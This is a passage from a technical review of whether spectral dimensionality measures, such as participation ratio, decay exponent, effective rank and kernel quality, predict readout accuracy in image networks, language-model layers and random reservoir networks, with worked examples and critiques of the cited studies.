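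*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) compared ordinary training of a whole network with an alternative method. Both produced broken power-law spectra, but the variance in the tail fell more slowly after ordinary training, and those networks were less robust. This is consistent with Gerum's robustness results, but the two methods differ in more than the spectrum, so the comparison can't isolate the spectrum's effect.

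Raising the exponent can also change how closely a network resembles the brain. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an image network without labels and penalized deviations from a target exponent in one of its late layers. They compared this layer with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. Without the penalty, the neurons' activity explained 12 percent of the variance in the network's units. With exponents between 1.2 and 1.6, it explained 29 percent, and the participation ratio was lower. The network's units became somewhat worse at predicting the neurons. A population with fewer dimensions is easier to predict, so the gain may not mean that the network had learned more of what the cortex represents. Kostousov and colleagues did not measure whether the network classified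 images better.

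## Trained image and language models: do spectral measures rank them by accuracy?

The experiments that set the decay exponent during training used small networks and gave different best values. Researchers can also check whether a score computed from the eigenspectra of many existing networks ranks them by accuracy. Such a score needs no labels, so an engineer with fifty versions of a network trained on unlabeled photographs could choose among them without paying anyone to label a test set.

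Most researchers freeze each network's weights and use its activity to compute one dimensionality score and one readout accuracy. The correlation between the two, across networks or layers, measures how well the score ranks them by accuracy. It is +1 if accuracy rises with the score in a straight line, −1 if accuracy falls in a straight line as the score rises, and 0 if there is no linear trend.

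### Correlations that come from something else

Dimensionality and accuracy can be correlated across networks even if dimensionality has no effect on accuracy. Suppose three small networks have participation ratios of 20, 30 and 40 and accuracies of 70, 69 and 68 percent, while three large ones have participation ratios of 60, 70 and 80 and accuracies of 80, 79 and 78 percent. Within each group, accuracy falls as the participation ratio rises, but the correlation over all six networks is +0.85 because the large networks have both higher participation ratios and higher accuracies.

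The training objective can have the same effect. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) counted the components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance in several image networks with 768 units. On a large photo collection, the count was 499 for DINO, which learns to respond similarly to different views of the same photograph, and 466 for SigLIP2, which learns from images with captions. It was 92 for a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, so a ranking that includes all three partly reflects their training objectives.

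The number of components also depends on the network's width. A 1,024-unit version of DINOv2, the successor to DINO, needed 671 components, while a 768-unit version needed 505. Both are about 66 percent of the available dimensions, so the difference in the raw count comes only from the number of units.

A *partial correlation* is the usual correction for such effects. The researcher fits one line that predicts accuracy from model size and another that predicts the score from model size, then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) applies this correction to 52 image classifiers from 13 architecture families, with 1.2 to 306 million parameters. The participation ratio of the last layer, computed from ImageNet photographs, had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy, which rose to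 0.67 after the correction for size. With the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

The correction removes only the linear effect of the variable it includes. In the same data, a network's number of layers correlated with its ImageNet accuracy at 0.64, and at 0.61 after correcting for size. The participation ratio is therefore hardly better than depth at predicting accuracy.

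Yadav also computed "total compression", the logarithm of the last layer's participation ratio divided by the first layer's. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.65, so networks that reduced dimensionality more tended to be more accurate. This is consistent with the positive correlation for the last layer if accurate networks start with a much higher participation ratio in the first layer. The first layer's value depends heavily on the architecture.

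Yadav argued that the relationship between dimensionality and accuracy is causal, because adding noise to the representations lowered accuracy. But noise pushes patterns across the readout's boundary regardless of how it changes dimensionality, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of dimensionality.

### Image networks from 2019 to 2024

Ansuini and colleagues (2019) compared image classifiers by intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a pattern within the data. Intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer had better test accuracy.

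This can be true even though a higher participation ratio was also associated with better accuracy in Yadav's classifiers. Estimates of intrinsic dimension use each pattern's nearest neighbors, which in a good classifier mostly belong to the same class as the pattern. A classifier with compact classes and widely spread centers can therefore have a low intrinsic dimension and a high participation ratio.

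In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) tested whether layers with decay exponents near 1, the value reported for mouse visual cortex, also have better readouts. They examined several layers of six convolutional networks and three vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. The readouts had to recognize objects in STL-10 and indoor scenes in MIT67, two datasets the networks had not been trained on. Most middle layers had exponents below 1 in the convolutional networks and above 1 in the transformers. In the deepest layers of all nine networks, the exponent was close to 1.

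If accuracy peaks at an exponent of 1, a single correlation over all layers would miss the peak, so the researchers analyzed exponents above and below 1 separately. An earlier version of the work, *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022), gives these correlations between exponent and accuracy:

| Readout task | Exponents above 1 | Exponents below 1 |
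|---|---|---|
| Objects (STL-10) | −0.92 | +0.49 |
| Indoor scenes (MIT67) | −0.67 | +0.71 |

The signs of the correlations are as expected if accuracy peaks at an exponent near 1. The main text of both versions gives −0.92 for both halves of the object data, but this is probably an error, since a negative correlation for exponents below 1 would mean that accuracy fell as the exponent approached 1. ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, did not follow the pattern for scenes when trained with labels.

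Depth could also explain these correlations. Deeper layers of a network trained on ImageNet are better at recognizing objects, and their exponents are closer to 1. Two quantities that change with depth will correlate across layers even if neither affects the other.

A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing networks of the same design. Agrawal and colleagues trained many copies of a ResNet without labels using Barlow Twins, a method that makes the responses to two altered versions of an image match while keeping the output units uncorrelated. They varied the learning rate, the size of the output and the weight given to keeping the units uncorrelated. The decay exponent tracked test accuracy over a wide range of settings, whereas the training error did not distinguish good networks from poor ones. Computing the exponent for CIFAR-10 took 3 seconds, compared with 48 for training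 a readout. However, the procedure they recommend still trains readouts for some of the networks to find which range of exponents works best.

Their theoretical argument has two parts. First, a readout trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, learns slowly along components with little variance, so the time to fit N training examples grows in proportion to N^α. For 1,000 examples, this is 1,000 units of time at α = 1 and a million at α = 2. Second, a smaller α raises the upper bound on the readout's error for new inputs. This part is weaker because a higher upper bound does not imply a higher error.

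Ghosh and colleagues also tested how wrong training labels affect accuracy by retraining the later layers of three ResNets on STL-10 with 15 percent of the labels made wrong. Accuracy fell from 91.8 to 88.5 percent and from 88.8 to 85.6 percent for the two networks originally trained without labels, using Barlow Twins and SimCLR respectively. It fell from 88.4 to 81.2 percent for the network originally trained with labels. The first two networks had exponents closer to 1, but with only three networks, the training method could explain their smaller drops just as well.

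In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing the network with the highest effective rank. They trained 110 ResNets with five self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, and tested them on 11 datasets. During training, such methods pass the network's output through a small extra network called a projector, which is usually discarded afterward. The researchers computed RankMe from the projector's output for 25,600 images and used it to predict how well a readout of the main network would do.

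RankMe uses singular values, while the effective rank defined earlier uses variances. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so small components have more influence on RankMe. For 1,000 components whose variances decay with an exponent of 1, the effective rank is about 180 and RankMe is about 790.

Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher RankMe were generally more accurate. The trend was clearest for DINO. On satellite images, all the networks were about equally accurate and there was no clear trend. On photographs of car models, the most accurate VICReg network did not have the highest RankMe. Garrido and colleagues warn against using RankMe to compare networks trained with different methods, since rank is only one of the things that affect accuracy.

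They then varied one training setting at a time and used each score to pick a value. The table gives the resulting ImageNet accuracy in percent for four of the nine settings:

| Setting varied | Best choice using labels | Choice by RankMe | Choice by decay exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7 | 59.7 | 36.2 |
| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9 | 56.5 | 51.5 |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 54.6 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
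| DINO, student temperature | 64.8 | 64.8 | 53.3 |

Over all nine settings, choosing by RankMe lost an average of 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, and choosing by the exponent lost 5.7. Most of the exponent's loss came from a few very bad choices. These accuracies are for readouts of the projector's output, whose eigenspectrum does not follow a power law well, which puts the exponent at a disadvantage. In readouts of the main network, RankMe still did better in most settings.

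Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) also found that image networks with higher effective dimensionality, which they call latent dimensionality, were better at predicting activity in visual cortex and at learning new categories. The result on new categories agrees with the few-example formula of Sorscher and colleagues, in which more within-class dimensions reduce the error. The cortex result is harder to interpret, because the regression used to predict cortical activity can fit more patterns when its inputs vary in many directions.

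### Detecting collapse without ranking good networks

Some self-supervised methods train a network to respond alike to altered copies of an image, which it can do by responding alike to every image. Safeguards in the training objective usually prevent this, but the responses can still vary along only a few directions. This partial failure is called *dimensional collapse*, and spectral scores detect it well.

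Garrido and colleagues explain why collapse hurts a readout. A readout for 100 classes computes 100 sums, one per class, and ideally each sum is high for its own class and low for the rest. If the patterns span only 20 dimensions, the sums can't vary independently enough to match this target. Adding dimensions allows a closer match, and so raises the limit on training accuracy, until the dimensions outnumber the classes.

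This argument limits how closely the sums can match their targets, which is not quite the same as limiting accuracy. Suppose 100 class centers lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A readout can assign every center to the right class using only two dimensions, since it picks the largest sum, but each center is only 0.03 from the nearest boundary. If the centers are still at distance 1 from their average but all equally far from one another, which takes 99 dimensions, each is 0.71 from the nearest boundary. Having too few dimensions therefore mainly reduces this margin. With photographs, whose patterns vary a great deal within each class, a smaller margin soon lowers accuracy.

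A network can have enough dimensions but lack the ones it needs to classify images. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which someone randomly reassigns a good network's activity patterns to different images. The set of patterns is the same, so the eigenspectrum and every score based on it are unchanged. But the patterns are no longer related to the images' classes, so a readout cannot use them to classify new images.

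The score can also change without affecting which labelings a readout can produce. Dividing each principal component by its standard deviation whitens the representation, which raises the participation ratio to the number of components. A readout can still produce exactly the same labelings if its weights are multiplied by the same standard deviations. Whitening affects only how easily the readout learns, for example when training penalizes large weights or labels are scarce.

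He and Ozay (2022), in *Exploring the Gap Between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that the degree of whitening affected accuracy on new inputs, particularly when there were few labels. They also developed a method that adjusts a network's decay exponent after training, which improved accuracy with few labels and on new tasks for several training methods and architectures. Because the method changes the exponent, this is better evidence that the exponent affects accuracy than a correlation across networks would be, but the benefit is mainly in learning from limited data.

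In one extreme case, dimensionality and accuracy both fell sharply. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* reports that fine-tuning the 1,024-unit DINOv2 to encode images for an image generator reduced the number of components needed for 90 percent of the variance from 671 to 124. The accuracy of a linear readout on ImageNet fell from 84.5 to 63.9 percent. A spectral score would have flagged this network, although fine-tuning also changed what the components represented.

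The choice of networks therefore affects how well a score appears to predict accuracy. Collapsed networks have both low scores and low accuracy, so including several in a sample produces a strong correlation. The correlation among the remaining networks may be weak or even negative.

### Why the sign can change

A classifier trained with labels needs to distinguish a fixed set of classes, so it can discard other variation. As training continues, the patterns of each class move closer together and the class centers spread out, approaching neural collapse. These two changes push the overall participation ratio in opposite directions.

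Suppose the centers of ten classes have a variance of 1 in each of nine directions, and variation within classes adds a variance of 0.1 in each of 500 other directions. The participation ratio is 249. If training reduces the within-class variance to 0.01 per direction, the ratio falls to 22, and it reaches 9 when that variance disappears, so a better classifier has a lower ratio in this case. But if the within-class variance is already negligible and the centers spread from three directions into nine, the ratio rises from 3 to 9 as the classifier improves.

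The second case may describe 11 networks that Yadav trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The last layer's participation ratio ranged from 1.9 in the least accurate network (84.0 percent) to 4.2 in the most accurate (95.3 percent), and its correlation with accuracy across the 11 networks is about 0.98. All the values were well below the 9 expected after complete collapse, so the increase probably reflects class centers spreading more evenly, though the total participation ratio can't confirm this.

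A general-purpose encoder such as DINO has no fixed set of classes. Variation within the classes of one task can separate the classes of another, as in the earlier example of images with eight attributes. An encoder tested on many tasks therefore benefits from keeping more dimensions than a classifier needs for one. Self-supervised encoders are also more likely to undergo dimensional collapse, which adds to the positive correlation.

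The sign of the correlation between compression and accuracy does not reliably carry over from one kind of network to another. Yadav tested 15 language models by having a readout sort news articles by topic. Total compression had a correlation of +0.69 with accuracy, compared with −0.65 for the image classifiers. The more accurate language models tended to reduce dimensionality less, or increase it more, between the first and last layers, so choosing a language model by the rule from image classifiers would tend to select a less accurate one. Model size does not explain this result, because its correlation with accuracy was only 0.07.

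### Choosing a layer in a language model

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (*Layer by Layer*, 2025) evaluated every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying and grouping texts, using trained readouts and other tests. The best layer was often near the middle, and on average it outperformed the last layer by 2 to 16 percent, depending on the model. In models trained to predict the next word, the last layer may be too specialized for that task to work best on others.

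Skean and colleagues described the layers by the entropy of the eigenvalues, whose exponential is the effective rank, but they did not center the activity. They computed this entropy in two ways. *Prompt entropy* measures how much the patterns for the words of one text differ from each other. *Dataset entropy* averages the patterns within each text first, so it measures how much the texts differ. A readout that classifies whole texts depends on differences between texts.

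In models that predict the next word from the preceding ones, the entropy dropped markedly in the middle layers. It changed less in BERT, which learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Image transformers trained to predict an image piece by piece showed the same drop, so the training objective seems to matter more than whether the inputs are words or images.

Chun and colleagues found instead that the participation ratio in Llama 3 rose toward the middle layers. The measurements need not conflict, because Chun and colleagues compared sentences with one another, and patterns for words within a text can become more alike while patterns for different texts become more distinct. The entropy was also computed without centering, so a few word positions with very strong activity would make it low even if the other patterns varied in many directions.

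*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found a modest correlation of −0.43 between the prompt entropy of Llama 3's layers, from the second onward, and performance on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Layers with lower entropy tended to perform better, and entropy accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in performance. But these are again layers of one model, and the correlation could arise only because both quantities change with depth.

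*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models* (Li et al., 2025) tracked effective rank and the decay exponent during training. Dimensionality first fell sharply, then rose, and later fell again while performance on downstream tasks improved. The relationship between dimensionality and performance can therefore change sign while a single model trains.

The most systematic test of these scores as a way to choose layers is *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026). It covers 25 language models and 13 datasets in all. The main comparison of scores uses 12 models of the same broad type as BERT, in 383 combinations of model, dataset, readout and other test conditions. For each combination, the researchers chose a layer by each score and compared its accuracy (or, for judgments of how similar two texts are, a correlation with human ratings) with that of the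 last layer:

| How the layer is chosen | Average gain over the last layer, in points | How often the choice is among the best three |
|---|---|---|
| Using test results for every layer | 3.00 | 100% |
| Combined index | 1.20 | 52% |
| Effective rank | 0.45 | 43% |
| Always the last layer | 0 | 39% |
| Participation ratio | −0.71 | 41% |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 35% |

Choosing the layer with the highest participation ratio was worse than always using the last layer, while choosing by effective rank was slightly better. Both scores summarize the same eigenspectrum, but effective rank, computed here from singular values as in RankMe, gives much more weight to small components. Those components may carry information that has little effect on the participation ratio.

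The combined index is the sum of four terms. The first increases with effective rank, and the second increases with intrinsic dimension and with how evenly the variance is spread. The third depends on how well the eigenspectrum fits a power law. The fourth contains no information about the activity and is highest for layers about four-fifths of the way through the model. Without the effective-rank term, the average gain falls from 1.20 points to zero. Removing the power-law term reduces it to 0.72, and removing the layer-position term reduces it to 0.73.

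Batra and colleagues conclude that how well a power law fits is a better guide to a layer's quality than how close the exponent is to 1. Surprisingly, the index gives a higher score to layers that fit a power law *less* well, possibly because bends and bumps in the spectrum mark groups of components with different roles, which a single slope averages away. However, the published tests remove the fit term without replacing it with the exponent, so they show that the fit is useful but not how much better it is than the exponent.

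Whether the best layer has a higher or lower effective rank than the last layer also depends on the task. For classifying single texts, the effective-rank term was on average 0.15 higher in the best layer, on the index's scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.22 lower for classifying pairs of texts and 0.72 lower for rating the similarity of two texts. A rule that always favors a higher effective rank would therefore favor the last layer over the best one for many similarity tasks.

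The best layer also depends on how the experimenter turns a text into one pattern. It was in the first third of the model in 61 percent of cases when readouts used the average over all words, and in the last third in 67 percent of cases when they used a single position that summarizes the text.

The combined index was less useful for models that generate text from left to right, the type used in current chatbots. For four small models of this type, tested only on multiple-choice questions, it improved on the last layer by 0.11 points.

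### Many dimensions or the right ones

*When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) compared readouts of the same networks with different numbers of dimensions. Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell combined frozen "experts", networks that others had trained to detect fake images of faces. Each expert provides hundreds or thousands of internal activities and two output values, one for "real" and one for "fake". They tested whether a linear readout of all the internal activities outperformed the best method that used only the outputs. They measured performance as the probability that a detector scores a random fake image higher than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. In the main test, the fakes came from an image generator that had not been used to train the combined detector.

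One group contained six experts with different architectures and the other contained four with the same architecture:

| | Six architectures | One architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, internal activities | 47.5 | 44.8 |
| Participation ratio, outputs | 2.55 | 1.87 |
| Performance using internal activities | 0.898 | 0.846 |
| Performance using outputs | 0.817 | 0.921 |

The internal activities had about 19 times the participation ratio of the outputs in the first group and 24 times in the second, but they improved performance in the first group and worsened it in the second. Pereira and colleagues conclude that dimensionality alone does not explain the pattern. The comparison covers only two groups, which also differ in their architectures and in the number and quality of their experts.

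A further test with the six architectures is more informative because it holds the number of dimensions constant. The researchers reduced the 9,984 internal activities to 12 values, two per expert, in two ways. The first used the two leading principal components of each expert, and a linear readout of these values scored 0.730. The second used the training labels to find two directions per expert that separated real images from fakes. A readout of these values scored 0.880, close to the 0.898 for all 9,984 activities.

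The comparison is not entirely equal, because finding the second set of directions required the labels and all the original activities. But it does show that the components with the most variance were not the ones that best distinguished real images from fakes. Adding principal components did not always raise the score, which was 0.772 with one per expert, 0.730 with two, 0.795 with four and 0.828 with eight. For the four experts with the same architecture, eight values chosen with labels scored 0.872, slightly more than the 0.846 for all 4,096 activities, although the difference was within the uncertainty.

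## Random recurrent networks tuned from order to chaos

Comparisons of trained models rarely isolate the effect of dimensionality. In a reservoir, an experimenter can change a single setting, such as the strength of the random connections, and train a new readout each time. As the connections get stronger, the network passes from order, in which the effects of old inputs die out, to chaos, in which small differences grow, and its activity usually spreads over more dimensions. Accuracy often improves at first, then drops near the onset of chaos.

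### Counting the dimensions of inputs and noise

Legenstein and Maass (2007), in *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models*, simulated circuits of 540 neurons that communicate by brief pulses called spikes. They tried ten values for the reach of the connections and nine for their strength, and built 20 random circuits for each of the 90 combinations. Each input was a copy of one of 80 fixed spike patterns, with the spike times randomly shifted by about 10 milliseconds. The task was to classify each input, using a linear readout, by which of two arbitrary groups its original pattern belonged to.

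The largest Lyapunov exponent was zero along a line that ran through the region of highest accuracy, but Legenstein and Maass found this an unsatisfactory way to predict accuracy. A line can't show how far the good region extends on either side, and the exponent doesn't explain why a circuit does well or badly. The best settings can also depend on the task, for example on whether the classes differ in spike timing or spike rate, while the exponent is the same for both.

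They proposed two other measures. Each is the rank of a table of activity patterns, meaning the number of patterns that are linearly independent:

- *Kernel quality* is the rank of the patterns that clearly different inputs produce. A high value is desirable, because a linear readout can give independent patterns any labeling.
- *Generalization rank*, as later papers call it, is the rank of the patterns that noisy versions of the same inputs produce. A low value is desirable, because a readout should treat these versions alike.

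The second measure is related to the *VC-dimension* of the readout, which is the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. Learning theory shows that a classifier's error on new examples is likely to be close to its training error if its VC-dimension is much smaller than the number of training examples. Legenstein and Maass proved that when the patterns have rank r, the VC-dimension is either r or r + 1. It is at least r by Cover's count, and at most r + 1 because any r + 2 points in an r-dimensional space can be divided into two groups that no flat boundary separates.

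### A worked example with four units

Suppose a reservoir has four units, each either active (1) or silent (0). It receives four different inputs, A to D, and then four noisy versions of A. The following patterns are made up to illustrate the three cases:

| Connections | Patterns for A, B, C, D | Kernel quality | Patterns for noisy versions of A | Generalization rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
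| Weak (order) | 1000, 1100, 1100, 1000 | 2 | 1000, 1000, 1000, 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 1000, 1100, 0110, 0011 | 4 | 1000, 1000, 1000, 1001 | 2 | 2 |
| Strong (chaos) | 1010, 0110, 1101, 0011 | 4 | 1010, 0100, 0111, 1000 | 4 | 0 |

The readout must output "yes" for A and C and "no" for B and D. This is impossible with weak connections because A and D produce the same pattern.

With intermediate connections, the weights 1, −2, 3 and −4 give a sum of +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. The same weights classify three of the four noisy versions of A correctly. With strong connections, the weights 5, −1, −2 and −1 also separate the four original patterns, but they classify only two of the noisy versions correctly, which is no better than guessing. The two networks have the same kernel quality, so only the generalization rank distinguishes them.

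Kernel quality tends to rise before the generalization rank, because differences that matter to the task are usually larger or more recent than those that don't. Consider a task where the correct class depends only on the last three inputs, so a difference from ten steps ago is irrelevant. Small differences change by a factor of about e^(λt) over t steps. At λ = −3, both the relevant and the irrelevant differences have practically vanished. At λ = −0.5, a difference from three steps ago keeps 22 percent of its original size and one from ten steps ago keeps 0.7 percent, so the relevant one is 33 times as large. At λ = +0.2, the older difference is four times as large as the recent one. The gap between the two ranks is therefore widest somewhere between strong order and strong chaos.

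In the terms used for object categories, kernel quality counts all the dimensions in which the patterns vary, and the generalization rank counts roughly the within-class ones. If noise disturbs the same directions for every input, kernel quality minus generalization rank is the number of noise-free directions that separate inputs. This criterion is strict because rank counts a direction the same way whether its variance is large or tiny. The difference therefore excludes directions with only a little noise, which a readout could still use if the classes are far enough apart.

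### How well the difference predicts accuracy

Legenstein and Maass computed kernel quality from 500 different spike patterns and the generalization rank from 500 noisy versions of four patterns. Kernel quality was too low in circuits with short, weak connections, and the generalization rank was too high in circuits with long, strong ones. Kernel quality minus the generalization rank was largest for roughly the same circuits that had the highest accuracy. Legenstein and Maass knew of no theoretical reason to subtract one measure from the other, so the support for doing so is purely empirical.

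Noise inside the neurons did not push every rank to its maximum, as it could in principle, because many neurons stayed silent. In the ordered circuits, a typical input made only about 100 of the 540 neurons fire, and the recorded activity of the others stayed at exactly zero unless the noise was strong enough to make them fire. Rounding each neuron's activity to one of 11 levels changed the results only slightly. In a network whose units are always active, the rank would depend much more on the smallest variance the experimenter chooses to count.

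Legenstein and Maass also tried a cruder measure. For each pair of inputs, they counted the neurons that fired for one input but not the other. They averaged this count over pairs of different patterns and subtracted the average over pairs of noisy versions of the same pattern. This difference matched the map of accuracy about as well as the previous measure did, although it measures distances between patterns rather than the number of independent directions.

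Büsing, Schrauwen and Legenstein (2010), in *Connectivity, Dynamics, and Memory in Reservoir Computing with Binary and Analog Neurons*, applied the rank measure to simpler networks of 150 units. At every step, all units received the same random input of +1 or −1. Each unit's output could take 2, 8 or 64 values. The researchers varied the number of connections each unit received and the spread of the connections' random strengths.

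The main task was parity, which extends XOR to more than two inputs. The readout had to report whether the number of −1s among three or five consecutive past inputs was even or odd. Büsing and colleagues scored the readout from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) at each delay between those inputs and the answer, then added up the scores. They got similar results with 50 randomly chosen functions of five inputs.

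To measure kernel quality, the network received 150 random input sequences. For the generalization rank, it received 150 sequences that all ended with the same three inputs, so any differences in the final activity came from older inputs. Both ranks were low in ordered networks and high in chaotic ones, and the difference between the two ranks was largest in networks between these extremes.

The measure also accounted for an effect of connectivity. Networks of two-valued units performed better with 3 incoming connections per unit than with 24, but the number hardly mattered for 64-valued units. With 24 connections, the two-valued networks passed from order to chaos abruptly and both ranks rose sharply almost together, so no setting gave a large difference between them. With 3 connections, the change was more gradual and the maximum difference was larger.

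For the 64-valued units, however, the rank difference missed part of the region with good performance and did not show that this region split into two branches. Büsing and colleagues reproduced the split with a distance-based measure. They calculated how far apart two copies of a network end up if one input two steps ago differs, then subtracted the distance that remains from a difference in the remote past. Like the count of neurons that fire for only one of two inputs, this measure reflects how strongly the network separates relevant inputs compared with irrelevant ones, and it does not take into account the number of directions involved.

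The Lyapunov exponent had similar limits as a predictor of performance. Networks of two-valued units performed best near the settings where the largest exponent was zero, but the match was less accurate for units with more values. Networks of those units performed poorly wherever the second-largest exponent was also positive, so chaos along two directions was a more reliable sign of failure than chaos along one.

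### Weak correlations across reservoirs

A measure can predict the general shape of the curve and still be a poor way to choose among particular networks. Chrol-Cannon and Jin (2014), in *On the Correlation between Reservoir Metrics and Performance for Time Series Classification*, tested 120 reservoirs of 135 spiking neurons on each of two tasks: identifying which of three rules was generating a signal, and identifying which of nine Japanese speakers had spoken a vowel. The reservoirs had three types of wiring, and their connections were either fixed or adjusted by one of three plasticity rules, which change a connection according to the activity of the neurons it joins.

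| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, signals | Correlation with accuracy, speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel quality | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Estimate of Lyapunov exponent | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Class separation | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the connections | 0.05 | −0.16 |

A correlation of 0.29 means that kernel quality accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in accuracy. The correlation is low partly because the relationship is nonlinear. Accuracy rose with kernel quality among reservoirs with low kernel quality, but the trend disappeared at higher values. Chrol-Cannon and Jin suggest that once a reservoir has enough distinct patterns for the number of classes, adding more brings no further benefit.

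The study measured only kernel quality, so these results don't test the difference between the two ranks. Kernel quality and the Lyapunov estimate also rose together so closely that the data can hardly distinguish their effects. The estimate contains an unknown constant factor, so it can't show which reservoirs were chaotic.

Differences between plasticity rules may account for some of the correlations. One rule gave the lowest kernel quality and the worst accuracy, which would produce a positive correlation between the two even if kernel quality had no effect among reservoirs with the same rule. That rule also tended to give higher class separation, which is the distance between class centers divided by one plus the spread within classes. This could help explain why class separation correlated negatively with accuracy in the speaker task, even though one would expect it to improve accuracy.

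### Images fed to a reservoir column by column

A rank counts large and tiny components equally. Morales and Muñoz instead measured how quickly the variance falls from one component to the next. They wanted to find out whether a reservoir's decay exponent is near 1, as reported for mouse visual cortex, when the reservoir classifies images best.

A reservoir expects a signal that changes over time, so they fed it each image one column of pixels at a time. A handwritten digit takes 28 steps. At step t, the activity of the units is

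x(t) = tanh(ε W_in u(t) + W_res x(t − 1)),

where u(t) is the current column, W_in holds the random input weights and W_res the random connections between units. The function tanh keeps every activity between −1 and 1. It is steep around zero and almost flat at both ends. Two settings control the behavior of the network:

- The *spectral radius* ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of W_res. Without input, weak activity along the corresponding direction is multiplied by about ρ at each step. Over 28 steps, this leaves 5 percent of it if ρ is 0.9, and multiplies it by 14 if ρ is 1.1 and tanh does not limit the growth.
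- The *input scaling* ε sets the strength of the input. Strong input pushes units toward the flat ends of tanh, where differences shrink. If the total input to a unit is 2, a small change in it changes the activity by only 7 percent as much. A network with ρ above 1 can therefore remain stable under strong input.

Morales and Muñoz first fed the 2,800 photographs from the mouse experiment to a reservoir of 2,000 units, trying many combinations of ρ and ε. They pooled the activity from all columns of all images and fitted a power law to the variances of its principal components. Over most of the range, the decay exponent α fell as ρ increased and rose as ε increased. The settings with α below 1 were almost exactly those with a positive Lyapunov exponent. Stronger recurrent connections thus made the network chaotic and spread its activity over more components, while stronger input suppressed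 the chaos and concentrated the activity in fewer components.

In ordered networks, each unit varied within its own narrow range. In chaotic networks, every unit swung across the full range and often stayed near the extremes, so the units became almost indistinguishable. Near the transition, units varied considerably but still differed from one another.

When the researchers set the Lyapunov exponent to about −0.005, the eigenspectra were most similar to the mouse's for the original photographs and for both sets of simplified ones. Adding random noise to the units flattened the raw spectrum, and cross-validated principal component analysis recovered the steeper one. Pospisil and Pillow later found that two exponents fit the mouse data better than one, which makes the similarity less striking.

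Morales and Muñoz tested classification of handwritten digits with a network of 500 units. They kept ε at 0.6, trained the readout on 20,000 digits and tested it on 10,000. The error was lowest, at about 2.2 percent, when the Lyapunov exponent was just below zero. Accuracy fell once the exponent became positive, and α dropped below 1 at about the same point.

### What the digit experiment can and cannot show

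The agreement between the three curves is clear, but the readout did not classify the activity whose spectrum the researchers measured. For each image, they fitted a matrix W and a constant vector w that predict the activity at one step from the activity at the previous one:

x(t + 1) ≈ W x(t) + w.

Morales and Muñoz then gave the entries of W and w to a linear readout. With 500 units, this is 500 × 501 = 250,500 numbers per image, so ten digit classes require about 2.5 million trained weights. For comparison, they mention a two-layer reservoir of 32,000 units that reached an error of 0.81 percent with 880,000 trained parameters. Their own reservoir has far fewer units, but its readout has nearly three times as many trained weights.

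This readout is linear in the fitted numbers, but those numbers depend nonlinearly on the activity. Each digit provides only 27 transitions for estimating a matrix of 250,000 entries, so the result depends heavily on the penalty on large weights. The exponent α describes the pooled activity of the units, not the dimensionality of the fitted matrices or how well the classes are separated in them.

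The study mapped the broad range of ρ and ε with the 2,000-unit reservoir and photographs, and used a different network to classify digits. The published curves for digits vary the dynamics at a single input scaling, although a few trial runs with other values gave similar results. The study therefore does not show whether a reservoir with a mouse-like spectrum classifies photographs well.

Another problem is that α and the Lyapunov exponent always changed together. A chaotic network amplifies the small differences between two similar drawings of a 7, which would lower accuracy whether or not it also changed the spectrum. One could isolate the effect of α by rescaling the principal components of the activity before training the readout, which changes α without changing the dynamics. As with whitening, any effect on accuracy would have to come from the penalty on large weights or from limited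 training data.

In Morales and Muñoz's network, an exponent α below 1 is better understood as a sign of high sensitivity to small changes in the image than as the loss of a smooth representation. They interpret it as a loss of smoothness based on the lower limit of 1 + 2/d from the mouse study. But the network only adds inputs and applies tanh a finite number of times, so its activity is a differentiable function of the image at any connection strength. Chaos only makes the derivative very large.

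A larger exponent means a faster decay, which leaves less variance in the later components and gives fine details less weight. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes a slower decay as a larger exponent and concludes that a larger exponent gives fine details more weight, but this error does not affect the measurements.

Morales and Muñoz are cautious about the word "chaos" because the standard definition assumes a system without changing input. The Lyapunov exponent is an average over a long run, but a digit lasts only 28 steps, so an image could make differences grow for a few columns even if they shrink on average.

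### Extra dimensions that do not follow the input

Kumar and Ganesan (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing Based on Parametrically-Driven Oscillators and Frequency Combs*, measured the participation ratio and the error of a linear readout in the same system. They simulated a reservoir with only two coupled vibrations, one of which has about half the frequency of the other. Each input value sets the strength of the force that drives the faster vibration. Depending on the force and its frequency, the system behaves in one of four ways:

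- **Below threshold**, only the faster vibration responds.
- In **parametric resonance**, the driven vibration passes energy to the slower one.
- In a **coherent comb**, the strength of the vibrations rises and falls periodically, which produces a series of evenly spaced frequencies.
- In a **chaotic comb**, these fluctuations become irregular.

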